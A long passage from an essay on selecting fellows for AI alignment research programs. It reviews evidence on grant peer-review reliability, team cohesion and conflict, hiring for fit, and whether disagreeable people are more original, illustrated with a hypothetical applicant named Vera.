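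Another of their findings has stronger support because reviewers were assigned at random. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal's topic scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest from it, perhaps because specialists notice more flaws. So if an alignment program sends each application to the mentor who knows the topic best, applicants in well-covered areas may face harsher reviews than those in areas no mentor knows. Vera's notes might lose points for being unusual but regain some because nobody on the panel works on her problem.

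In most records of real funding decisions, risky work does worse. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied renewal decisions for more than 100,000 grants between 1980 and 2015 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. They measured risk in four ways, including how far a scientist had moved from earlier work and how much the research differed from the rest of its field. On all four measures, NIH renewed the riskier grants at markedly lower rates. The gap was larger for new investigators, which is worrying for fellowships because most of their applicants are new.

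*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes similar penalties at the European Research Council and in a Swiss funding program. *Peer review*, a paper on risk tolerance, reports an experiment in which experienced grant reviewers read short summaries of proposals. In every scenario, most thought the riskier version deserved a worse score. The response rate was low and the reviewers never saw full proposals, but the result fits the funding records.

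The evidence is mixed on whether funders penalize novelty. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) reports no statistically significant link between a proposal's novelty and its success at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. Applicants with more citations and more past success in winning grants did better, and newcomers have little of either.

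Reviewers who mark down risky projects may be judging them accurately, since risky projects often fail. But if a program hopes for one breakthrough among twenty fellows, even a fair estimate of a project's average result is the wrong basis for ranking. How good the result could be if the idea works matters more.

Averaging reviewers' scores can make this worse. *Choose Your Moments*, a paper on how funding agencies use reviews, points out that agencies typically rank proposals by a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. If Vera's two readers gave her 9 and 4 while Colin's gave him 7 and 7, Colin would rank higher even though only Vera excited a reader.

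### How far do reviewers agree?

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

But NIH had already funded all 25 of those applications, so this is range restriction again. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) explains why the finding doesn't mean that reviewing is arbitrary. Agreement is usually measured by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. If all the applications are excellent, they barely differ, and nearly all the variation comes from reviewers' quirks. Using data on the full range of applications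 to two organizations, the paper found reliabilities above 0.6.

A two-stage funding competition showed the same pattern. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* reports that the reliability of ratings was 0.54 in the first stage and 0.25 in the second, which included only the best third of applicants. The two stages used different criteria, so the narrower range of applicants may not explain the whole drop. First-stage reviewers agreed most about applicants' productivity (0.50) and least about their vision (0.35), though vision is probably closer to what a program recruiting theorists wants to know.

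*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Chance explains some of this gap, because most applications fall below the funding line and two reviewers will often happen to put the same one there. The gap still suggests that a panel can reject poor applications with more confidence than it can choose among good ones.

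*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest and newest study of reviewer agreement, draws on 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few of them would not help much. Reviewers whom funders had picked for their expertise disagreed roughly 15% more than the others, though they may have received the hardest applications.

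A score's correlation with later originality, or with any other outcome, can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.25, one reader's score can correlate at most 0.5 with the outcome, and only if the quality that readers agree on is exactly the one the program wants.

More readers raise the limit, provided they score independently. The standard formula is:

reliability of an average = n × R / (1 + (n − 1) × R)

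Here n is the number of readers and R is the reliability of one. If R is 0.25, the average score of three readers has a reliability of 0.5, and it takes nine readers to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues estimated that their four funders would need between 8 and 14. Suppose one reader's score correlates with originality at 0.2. The average of three readers would then correlate at about 0.28, and the program in the example would admit about 18% of its most original applicants instead of 13%. This assumes that readers' mistakes are independent. If all the readers dislike unfamiliar ideas, adding more readers only makes the panel reject those ideas more consistently.

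A selection committee that agrees after discussion has little reason to think another committee would have chosen the same people. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presented results from mock panels that scored applications before and after discussing them. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was slightly below zero.

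### Do better scores go to better research?

Reviewers' scores can be right on average even when individual reviewers disagree. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants with the research the grants produced. Among scientists with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 19% fewer high-impact papers. Reviewers had apparently noticed something in the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs, and it helped them predict highly cited work as well as routine output.

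Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%. They argued that this was the range that mattered, because NIH by then rarely funded anything below it. Within that range, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant with above-median citations had a better score than one with below-median citations only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations at all.

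The two analyses are compatible because panels can tell very good proposals from mediocre ones, but their rankings among the best are close to useless. Scores that explain 1% of the variation among the top fifth have a correlation of about 0.1 with results in that group. If scores and results followed a bell curve, the correlation among all applications would be roughly 0.2, which would put NIH panels between the second and fourth rows of the earlier table. This estimate is rough and concerns citations rather than originality.

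Neither analysis includes the projects NIH turned down, so nobody knows how many of those would have succeeded. NIH reviewers judge experienced scientists who propose detailed plans in established fields. An alignment program has to judge beginners in a field without agreed methods, so its reviewers will probably do worse.

### What is still informative

No study has measured how well any selection method predicts theoretical breakthroughs in alignment, so programs have to rely on the closest evidence available. Research on hiring most clearly supports looking at samples of the work itself, which for a theorist means original work they have already done. If Q is as steady as Sinatra and colleagues found, a good idea in the past is some evidence of good ideas to come. The evidence is better if selectors can see how the applicant reached the idea, because one clever result may be luck or a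 supervisor's suggestion. Vera's sixty pages would let a careful reader check whether she notices the weak points in her own definition and what she does about them.

Past work is less useful for judging very young applicants, who have had little time to do any. It also favors people who could afford to spend months on unpaid research. Programs can reduce both problems by setting a work sample, but the task has to suit the kind of researcher they want. Asking applicants to replicate a published result will find Iterators. To find Connectors, a program could give applicants a confused concept from the field, allow a week or two to improve it, and have them defend their answer to someone who disagrees. A longer task gives people time to abandon a bad first idea, which is a large part of theoretical work and hard to observe in an afternoon. But applicants may now get much of their answer from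 an AI model, so the defense may be more informative than the written work.

Direct collaboration probably gives selectors the most information, because it is a very long work sample in which an expert can watch an applicant choose problems as well as solve them. Most of yams and colleagues' interviewees also favored long contact for spotting Connectors, though this is opinion. People who work together come to like or dislike each other, which can distort their judgment of the ideas. A single mentor's judgment is also unreliable, even after a month with someone.

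For ordinary jobs, Sackett and colleagues estimate that a weighted combination of six common measures has a validity of about 0.61, well above that of the best single measure. Nobody has shown that a combination would predict originality as well, and small programs lack the data to work out the best weights. They can still have several people separately score past work, a set task and a structured interview before anyone discusses the applicant. Where the scores disagree sharply, as they would for someone like Vera, a few days of paid joint work would reveal more than another interview, including how the applicant behaves once an argument is over.

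## Do cohesive teams produce more new ideas?

A program that asks how applicants behave after an argument assumes that people who get along do better research together. Psychologists have tested a version of this assumption by studying whether more cohesive teams in ordinary workplaces are more innovative. In these studies, innovation means both thinking of new ideas and putting them into practice, but alignment theorists mostly need to think of new ideas. If cohesion mainly helps teams put ideas into practice, cohesive teams could be more innovative at work without being more likely to make a theoretical breakthrough.

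### What three decades of workplace studies found

Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado, in *Team-Level Predictors of Innovation at Work*, a 2009 meta-analysis, pooled 104 studies with about 50,000 participants. They compared cohesion with other features of a team, including:

- vision, meaning clear goals that the members are committed to;
- support for innovation, meaning that colleagues and managers expect new ideas and help people try them;
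- task orientation, a shared concern for high standards that leads members to check and criticize one another's work;
- participative safety, meaning that members share in decisions and feel safe speaking up;
- job-relevant diversity, or differences in members' professions, knowledge and skills.

The table gives each feature's correlation with innovation. The last two columns separate studies in which people rated their own innovation from studies in which supervisors, peers or experts rated it.

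| Feature of the team | All studies | Self-rated innovation | Independently rated innovation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Communication with outsiders | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Support for innovation | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Task orientation | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Communication within the team | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Cohesion | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Job-relevant diversity | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
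| Participative safety | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Conflict over the task | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| Conflict between personalities | −0.09 | −0.17 | 0.02 |

More cohesive teams were more innovative, with a correlation of 0.31, but clear goals, contact with outsiders and support for new ideas were all more strongly linked to innovation. The correlation for cohesion comes from only 11 of the 104 studies, and it ranged from about 0.04 to 0.57 across the middle 80% of settings. All the figures are corrected for measurement error. Before the correction, the overall correlation for cohesion was 0.25.

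### Why self-ratings exaggerate the link

Researchers nearly always measure cohesion by asking the team's members. If the same people also rate the team's innovation, anything that biases both ratings in the same direction will raise the correlation. Someone who enjoys their job may rate everything highly. Others may try to keep their answers consistent, or may believe that close teams are creative and answer accordingly.

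A general feeling of contentment that raises both ratings could easily account for the gap between 0.51 and 0.19. Suppose the true correlation is 0.19 and contentment accounts for about 40% of the variation in each rating. The correlation between the ratings will then be 0.51, even if contentment doesn't lead to any new ideas.

Long-standing teams rated themselves as less innovative than newer teams rated themselves (−0.37), but other people rated the long-standing teams as slightly more innovative (0.13). Perhaps members of long-standing teams get bored and stop noticing what is new in their work.

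Independent raters make mistakes too. A supervisor may never hear about a good idea that the team dropped, or may favor teams that seem happy. Objective counts, such as patents, would avoid both problems, but Hülsheger and colleagues give no separate figure for cohesion based on them. Still, 0.19 is probably closer to the truth than 0.51, and it is a weak correlation. If cohesion and innovation both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56% of the more cohesive half of teams will also be in the more innovative half. With a correlation of 0.51, it would be 67%.

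### Commitment to the work and liking for one another

These figures do not separate task cohesion from social cohesion. Vision comes close to task cohesion because it includes commitment to shared goals. Its correlation with independently rated innovation was twice that of cohesion in general, which suggests that caring about the same problem matters more than friendship.

Mullen and Copper (1995), in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, tested this more directly, though for performance in general rather than new ideas. They pooled 66 tests from 49 papers and found an average correlation of 0.25 between cohesion and performance. They then assessed how much each study's measure of cohesion reflected commitment to the task, liking for the other members, or pride in the group, for example by counting the questionnaire items on each. Effects were larger in studies that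 put more weight on commitment to the task. After controlling for that, extra weight on liking or pride made no clear difference.

Beal, Cohen and colleagues (2003) disagreed in *Cohesion and performance in groups*. In their meta-analysis, all three components of cohesion were independently related to performance, so liking one's colleagues may be useful. But cohesion was more closely related to how efficiently groups worked than to how effective they were, and a research group can produce papers efficiently without those papers being useful.

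The correlation between cohesion and performance also depends on the kind of group. Mullen and Copper found a correlation of 0.54 in sports teams, but only 0.20 in real groups outside sports and the military. Theoretical research has little in common with sports, so the lower figure is the better guide.

A program can therefore assess commitment to the work separately from likability. Vera wrote sixty pages about machine goals unprompted, so she is plainly committed to the problem. Her interview gives some reason to worry about social cohesion, but the evidence of a benefit is weaker for social cohesion than for commitment to the work.

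### Does cohesion bring success, or success bring cohesion?

People enjoy belonging to a group that is doing well, so good research might cause much of the friendship in a productive cohort. An organizer who remembers a close and productive cohort may therefore overestimate how much the friendship helped the research.

Seven of the studies that Mullen and Copper collected measured both cohesion and performance at more than one time, between 9 and 270 days apart. Performance correlated at 0.51 with later cohesion, while cohesion correlated at 0.25 with later performance. After adjusting for how cohesive and successful the groups already were, Mullen and Copper estimated an effect of 0.36 from performance to cohesion and 0.08 from cohesion to performance. They urge caution about the result. Researchers dispute how well this method identifies causes, and a third factor, such as a good leader,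 could raise both cohesion and performance.

Experiments give better evidence that cohesion itself has some effect on performance. In 23 tests, experimenters made some groups more cohesive than others and then compared their performance. The average correlation was 0.22, nearly as high as in studies that only measured cohesion. However, all the groups had between three and five members and existed only for the experiment. Cohesion might make such a group work harder for an afternoon without making it more likely to rethink a field's basic concepts.

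Recent meta-analyses have done little to settle whether cohesive teams produce more new ideas. *Building Blocks of Idea Generation and Implementation in Teams* (Byron, Keem and colleagues, 2022) drew on 134 field studies and 35 studies of student teams, but found a shortage of research on how team members work together. It found that teams were more creative and innovative when members depended on one another's work, shared goals and had a leader who supported their autonomy. A program can arrange all three conditions after it has chosen its fellows.

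There is also little sign that the right mix of individuals reliably makes a group creative. *Stage 2 Registered Report Personal factors and group creative outcomes* is a meta-analysis whose research plan a journal reviewed before anyone knew the results, which makes disappointing findings harder to bury. It reports only a weak positive link between group creativity and self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do what a task requires. *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness* (Qu, 2024), a dissertation on personality and other deep-level traits in teams, suggests that organizations should focus on developing the teams they have, since composing teams for better performance is often impractical.

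### When disagreement helps

Cohesion might also do harm if members who like one another avoid arguing. Researchers distinguish task conflict, such as a dispute over whether a proof works, from relationship conflict, such as two people disliking each other. Many have hoped that task conflict improves a team's ideas, even if relationship conflict damages them.

Correlations between task conflict and innovation varied widely across the studies that Hülsheger and colleagues collected, from 0.56 in one study to −0.41 in another. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) pooled 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found almost no average relationship between task conflict and performance. The relationship was more positive when task conflict seldom came with relationship conflict, when the group was a top management team, and when researchers measured financial results or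 the quality of decisions.

An update with more than twice as many samples is less encouraging. In *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun (2025) found that task conflict went with slightly worse performance on average (−0.09), and that top management teams handled it no better than others. Their estimates for innovation are 0.05 for task conflict, which is not statistically significant, and −0.24 for relationship conflict. The −0.24 comes from 29 samples, so it should replace the estimate of almost zero from Hülsheger and colleagues, who had only six studies of relationship conflict and innovation. Personal hostility probably goes with fewer new ideas, although failure may also make people hostile.

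The finding that has held up best is that task conflict does more harm when it comes with relationship conflict. The regression by Yuan and colleagues predicts a correlation of about 0.07 between task conflict and performance in samples where the two kinds of conflict are unrelated, and −0.25 where they correlate at 0.8. People who are already on bad terms may hear an objection to their argument as an insult.

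The wording of survey questions also affects the results. Studies that asked teams about debates and discussions found a more favorable relationship with performance than studies that used the most common questionnaire, which asks about conflicts and disagreements. Members of a team that enjoys arguing may not think of it as conflict.

How a team handles its disputes seems to matter, as well as how many it has. DeChurch (2013) combined 45 studies of 3,218 teams and found that ways of handling conflict explained 13% of the variation in performance beyond what the amount of task and relationship conflict explained. When Vera told a mentor that his agenda rested on a confusion, she started a task conflict. Her interview doesn't show whether she can keep such a dispute from becoming personal, which also depends partly on the mentor.

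### Groupthink

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. He developed the idea from American foreign policy failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Starting from famous failures makes it easy to find signs of excessive harmony in them and overlook equally harmonious groups that decided well.

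Laboratory experiments have given Janis's theory little support. Cohesion alone does not reliably make groups decide worse. Janis thought cohesion was dangerous mainly in combination with other conditions, such as isolation from outside opinion and a leader who states a preferred answer early. Experimenters can't easily recreate these conditions with students in an hour, so their results count most strongly against the simple version of the theory, in which friendship alone makes decisions worse.

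Hülsheger and colleagues suggest groupthink as one reason participative safety was so weakly linked to innovation. Members who prize a pleasant atmosphere might hesitate to criticize one another's ideas. But they did not test this explanation. Three studies also supplied more than half of the participants behind the participative safety figure, so the figure may reflect something peculiar to those studies.

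For an alignment program, the risky combination would be a close cohort that rarely meets outsiders and works under a senior researcher whose views everyone knows. Inviting a skeptical visitor is an easier precaution than admitting people who dislike one another.

### Small teams and disruptive papers

Members of larger groups tend to like their group less, so organizers who want cohesion may prefer small teams. Small teams may also be more likely to produce new ideas. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans published *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, an analysis of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams more often introduced ideas that displaced earlier work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when they compared work by the same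 person in teams of different sizes.

Their measure relies on citations. If a paper changes how researchers approach a problem, later authors may cite it without citing the older work it built on. The disruption index is:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If ten papers cite only the new one, two cite both and eight cite only its references, D is (10 − 2) / 20, or 0.4.

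The index is affected by things unrelated to originality. If a database is missing a paper's whole reference list, b and c are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A long reference list lowers the score, because later authors are more likely to cite at least one item on it. Large teams will therefore look less disruptive if they write longer reference lists. Alexander Petersen and colleagues made this criticism and reanalyzed the relationship between team size and disruption. They found that the relationship was very small overall, and that above about eight authors, larger teams were more disruptive.

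Workplace studies don't show an advantage for small teams either. Hülsheger and colleagues found that independent raters judged larger teams somewhat more innovative (0.24), and Byron and colleagues found no relationship with team size. Larger teams have more people to carry out an idea, which helps with workplace innovation but matters less for a new definition or theorem. Small teams also aren't necessarily cohesive, since two coauthors can dislike each other. The evidence gives programs some reason to let theorists work alone or in pairs if they wish, but no reason to expect breakthroughs from a team because it is small.

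### What carries over to a cohort with separate projects

Most of this research concerns teams that produce something together. It applies fairly directly to AI Safety Camp, where each team shares a project, although three months online is a short time to build cohesion. Refine's fellows, by contrast, each set out to develop their own agenda, so their cohort had more in common with people who share an office than with a product team.

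Cohesion probably matters less in a cohort whose members work mostly independently. *A Meta-Analysis of Cohesion and Performance* (Gully, Devine and Whitney, 1995) found that cohesion was more closely related to performance when members depended on one another to do their tasks. Beal and colleagues also found a stronger relationship in teams whose members worked together more intensively. Mullen and Copper found hardly any difference, with correlations of 0.25 for groups whose tasks required a lot of interaction and 0.22 for other groups, but only 13 of their 66 tests involved those other groups.

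Cohesion can matter even when people work on separate projects. In four of the studies that Hülsheger and colleagues used, individual employees' innovation correlated at 0.33 with how cohesive they thought their team was. The figure may be too high, because some of the employees may have rated their own innovation. A link is still plausible, because a fellow who trusts the person at the next desk is more likely to show them a half-finished argument and learn early that it fails.

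Members of such a cohort mainly give one another conversation, so the findings on communication may be more useful than those on cohesion. Contact with outsiders had a stronger link with independently rated innovation (0.36) than communication within the team did (0.26), though the figure for outsiders comes from only five studies. The two kinds of communication can compete for time. In a 1982 study of research and development teams, Ralph Katz found that the longer a team had been together, the less its members talked to experts elsewhere. Most such teams last far longer than twelve weeks, but fellows who share housing, meals and an office could cut back on outside contact sooner.

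Suppose that admitting someone like Vera lowered the cohort's cohesion by half a standard deviation, which would be a lot for one person among twenty. Even if the correlation of 0.19 were entirely causal and applied fully to separate projects, a rough calculation suggests that the group's innovation would fall by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. If she instead raised relationship conflict by half a standard deviation, the newer estimate of −0.24 would imply a fall of about 0.12 standard deviations. These averages can't rule out much greater damage from one harmful member, but they give little reason to reject an original applicant just for making the group less close.

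## Whom does a cohesion screen turn away?

Selectors rarely say they are screening for cohesion. They talk about "fit", which can mean several things. Which applicants they reject, and whether rejecting them helps the group, depends on what they are judging.

### Four things called fit

| What selectors judge | What they might ask themselves | What the answer could predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking | Would I enjoy having dinner with this person? | How pleasant the program is for the selectors and people like them |
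| Shared beliefs or mission | Does this person care about our problem and see it as we do? | Satisfaction, and perhaps staying in the field |
| Skill at collaborating | Does this person listen, show drafts early and finish their share? | The quality of joint work |
| Absence of harmful conduct | Has this person bullied, harassed or deceived anyone? | Whether others will suffer or leave |

An applicant can do well on one of these and badly on another. A charming person may never write their half of a joint paper. Vera's interviewer probably didn't enjoy meeting her, and she disputes one mentor's views, but she plainly cares about the problem. Her former collaborator used the word "exhausting", which raises a doubt about working with her, but nobody has accused her of doing harm. If a selector gives her two out of five for fit, the rest of the committee can't tell which of these lowered her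 score.

A program can reasonably want fellows who share its mission and care whether powerful AI systems do what people intend. Expecting them to share its beliefs about which research is promising is a much bigger demand. In a pre-paradigmatic field, someone who proposes a new agenda probably thinks the existing ones have missed something, so a selector who marks down disagreement may reject the people a theory program is meant to find.

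### Choosing people to be stranded with

The best-known study of hiring for fit, Rivera's *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), concerns how much interviewers like a candidate. It drew on 120 interviews with people who hired for elite American banks, law firms and consulting firms, and on nine months inside one firm's recruiting department. More than half of the interviewees ranked fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage, above analytical thinking and communication. They usually took fit to mean shared pastimes, background and manner, and they treated the skills needed to deal with clients as separate.

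About four-fifths of the interviewers used some version of the "airplane test", in which they considered whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate. Many used themselves as the standard, reasoning that anyone who got on with them would get on with others at the firm.

The results could be arbitrary. Rivera showed some interviewees an invented résumé for a candidate, Blake, who rowed and played lacrosse and squash. A hiring manager at a law firm that saw itself as scrappy turned him down because of those sports, though his grades were good enough and he had relevant experience. A manager at a more genteel bank picked him because of them. At the firm where Rivera did her fieldwork, a real candidate had solved his practice business problem well and spoken articulately. One manager argued that he was too intellectual, citing his taste for 18th-century literature and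 avant-garde film, and the firm didn't invite him back.

The interviewees chose this way because they worked very long hours, wanted company they would enjoy, and hoped that people who fitted in would stay. They also thought the work needed little specialized skill, so they saw little risk in passing over a cleverer candidate. Theoretical research is hardly work that any bright graduate can pick up in training, so that risk is greater for a residential research fellowship, even though the same long hours and shared meals make the airplane test tempting there.

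Rivera chose elite firms partly because culture would be easy to observe there. The applicants had already passed a filter on university and grades, which leaves more room for hobbies to affect who gets hired. Other employers may care less about fit. Rivera studied how the firms chose people but did not measure how well the hires performed.

The evidence is less clear on whether academics favor people like themselves. Rivera cites research by Michèle Lamont, who found that scholars judging prestigious fellowships were more likely to recommend proposals close to their own interests. In the medical school experiment described earlier, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. Lamont's panelists came from other disciplines and discussed applicants as a group, which may explain the difference.

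### What a match with the organization predicts

Psychologists more often define fit as a match between a person's values and an organization's, which is closer to shared mission than to liking. In a 2006 meta-analysis, *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*, Arthur, Bell and colleagues asked whether this match is good enough to use as a hiring test. Fit correlated at 0.31 with attitudes such as job satisfaction, 0.24 with staying in the job and only 0.15 with performance. The correlation with performance varied so much between settings that it was probably zero or negative in some.

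Fit correlated more weakly with how well people did their assigned tasks (0.10) than with extras such as helping colleagues (0.22). Attitudes also seemed to explain much of the link between fit and performance. When Arthur and colleagues accounted for satisfaction, commitment and intentions to leave, the correlation fell from 0.15 to 0.06. People who fit in may work slightly better mainly because they are happier, and a program can make its fellows happier without screening for fit.

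All the performance data came from people who already had the job. Some misfits had presumably not applied, not been hired or already left, so range restriction may have weakened the correlation. Arthur and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because fit predicted attitudes slightly better among employees than among applicants. But they had no comparison like this for performance, so the correlation for applicants could be somewhat higher than 0.15.

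*Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) pooled 172 studies and separated fit with the organization from fit with one's immediate group. Fit with the group is the better comparison for a cohort of twenty.

| Outcome | Fit with the organization | Fit with the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job satisfaction | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Commitment to the organization | 0.51 | 0.19 |
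| Intention to quit | −0.35 | −0.22 |
| Time spent in the job | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Overall performance | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Fit with the group also correlated at 0.27 with cohesion, so choosing people who match a group may make the group somewhat closer. The gain in performance is small, and the correlation of 0.19 comes from only nine samples.

Even these modest numbers may overstate the value of fit. Fit and helpfulness toward colleagues correlated at 0.45 when the same person rated both, but at only 0.06 when different people rated them. The pattern for overall performance was less regular, but the drop for helpfulness gives mentors reason to doubt their own memory that the fellows who fitted in were also the most generous.

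The evidence is mixed on whether hiring for fit keeps people from leaving, which is how employers often justify it. People who fit in say they intend to stay, but Kristof-Brown and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.14 between fit with the organization and actually leaving. Arthur and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.38, between shared values and staying, but from only five studies. Few people leave a twelve-week fellowship early, but its organizers may care whether fellows are still working on alignment three years later, and shared values could plausibly help with that. This would be a reason to ask applicants why the problem matters to them, but not to ask whether they would be good company at an airport.

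The evidence for screening on collaborative skill is stronger than the evidence for screening on fit. Arthur and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that structured interviews about interpersonal skills correlate at 0.40 with job performance, nearly three times the figure for fit. That estimate concerns ordinary jobs, and it may be too high, since later research has lowered the estimates for structured interviews in general. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a program worried about teamwork should ask about collaborative skill rather than screen for fit. It could ask every applicant to describe a time when a collaborator rejected their idea, and score how the applicant responded.

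### Interviewers trust their impression of fit

A selector's impression that a candidate fits can differ greatly from how well the candidate matches the group. Kristof-Brown and colleagues compared two kinds of studies. In some, people rated directly how well a candidate fitted. In others, researchers measured the candidate and the organization separately, then calculated the fit from those measurements. Direct impressions correlated at 0.70 with the intention to hire and at 0.50 with job offers, while fit calculated from separate measurements correlated at 0.18 and 0.03, respectively.

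Recruiters thus acted on an impression that had little to do with measured similarity. They may have noticed things the questionnaires missed, or they may have decided they wanted someone and then called that person a good fit. Either way, a program that lets interviewers score "fit" without defining it should expect the score to strongly influence who gets in, and should have little confidence about what the score measures.

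The US Office of Personnel Management's *Job-Fit Measures* describes research on using fit measures to screen applicants out as "still in its infancy". It says employers typically give these measures before any other test, so that applicants who dislike what they learn about the job can withdraw. An alignment program could give applicants the same chance by publishing an honest account of a normal week.

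### Newcomers adapt

Selecting for fit makes most sense if a person's fit stays the same after they are hired. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, tested whether it does, using 10.24 million emails that 601 employees of an American technology firm exchanged over five years. They measured how closely each person's language matched their colleagues' each month. The average newcomer began well below the firm's norm and reached it by the end of the first year.

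Employees' initial fit and how quickly they adapted both predicted whether they would keep their jobs. Those who started one standard deviation higher on fit had a more than 40% lower risk of dismissal. But newcomers who started low and adapted quickly did better than those who started high and adapted slowly. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the capacity to adapt is "at least as important" as initial fit.

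That comparison somewhat favors adaptation, because it contrasts the fastest 5% of adapters with the slowest 5% but compares starting points only at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The analysis also includes only 68 people whom the firm dismissed. Dismissal is an imperfect way to judge research, because colleagues may push out someone who works well but writes differently.

The firm strongly emphasized hiring for cultural fit, yet its newcomers still varied widely in how well their language fitted in. Its interviewers either couldn't detect this kind of fit or were judging another kind.

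The average employee took a year to adapt, so a program can't count on a twelve-week fellow adjusting fully before leaving. But adaptation was fastest at the start, so some of the awkwardness an interviewer sees will probably fade within weeks. A program that wants new theory should hope that fellows adapt selectively, so that Vera, for example, learns how her cohort likes to receive criticism but keeps offering it.

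### How groups grow more alike

When a program repeats the same biased decision over several cohorts, it loses applicants and can also change who applies and who does the selecting. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organizations become more uniform through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition, as Jackson and Chung explain in *The People Make the Place Complicated* (2008). People apply to organizations whose members seem like them, the members pick applicants who resemble themselves, and those who turn out to be different leave. Schneider expected this uniformity to make organizations ingrown and slow to change.

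A hypothetical program shows how two of these steps reinforce each other. Suppose 60% of applicants, and 60% of past fellows, hold the field's majority view about what matters. A past fellow interviews each applicant and is twice as likely to pass someone who shares their own view. The next cohort will be 63% majority, and its members will interview applicants for the one after. If applicants stay at 60%, the majority's share of each cohort levels off at about 65%. But if people also decide whether to apply by looking at the latest cohort, so that the applicants come to mirror it, the share reaches 83% after five cohorts and keeps rising, even though no interviewer becomes more biased.

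In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues tested about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations and found that managers in the same organization tended to have similar personalities. This supports part of Schneider's model, but it doesn't show that the organizations had become more uniform over time, or which step in the model made the managers similar. Managers at a bank, for example, might resemble one another because banking in general attracts a certain sort of person.

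Tests of the separate steps have been less favorable. *Do People Make the Place?* reports that, among people with offers from two organizations, those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement but in no other need measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reports no relationship between personality similarity and who left an organization.

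These studies measured personality and needs. Selection may work differently for beliefs about research, since applicants can read what a program's mentors have published and decide whether they would be welcome. Attrition probably matters little during a twelve-week program, but it could matter afterward if fellows with unusual views find no mentor or funder and leave the field. Alignment programs are also young and often recruit mentors and staff from former participants, so a slight preference for familiar views could compound faster than in a large company.

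### Are abrasive people more original?

Some organizers might accept all this and still reject abrasive applicants, while others might admit them because they believe original people are often unpleasant. Earlier evidence about scientists gave little support for that belief. Hunter and Cushenbery (2015), in *Is Being a Jerk Necessary for Originality?*, examined it in the laboratory, where they could separate having an idea from getting others to use it.

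In their first experiment, 201 students took a personality test and each wrote a marketing plan for an online university, according to the magazine Pacific Standard. They then repeated the task in groups of three. When students worked alone, disagreeable students' ideas were no more original than those of the others. But the groups used more of the disagreeable students' ideas.

The second experiment put 291 people into online groups with confederates, who worked for the experimenters but posed as ordinary participants. Hunter and Cushenbery varied how the confederates responded to new ideas and how original the confederates' own ideas were. Disagreeable people shared more original ideas only when the confederates offered original ideas but the group did not support new ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Disagreeable Personality Can Help Get Original Ideas Noticed* reports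 that disagreeable people produced less creative proposals when the confederates were both supportive and creative.

A disagreeable person in a hostile group may keep defending an odd idea after a kinder person has dropped it. In a friendly group there is no hostility to overcome, and Cushenbery told The Statesman, a student newspaper, that people in such groups don't have to be jerks to be heard. This is encouraging for programs because they have more control over how their seminars treat a half-formed idea than over anyone's personality.

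If disagreeable students' ideas in the first experiment were no more original but their groups used them more, the groups may have neglected equally good ideas from quieter members. Similarly, one forceful fellow in a cohort could draw others onto an agenda by arguing hard for it.

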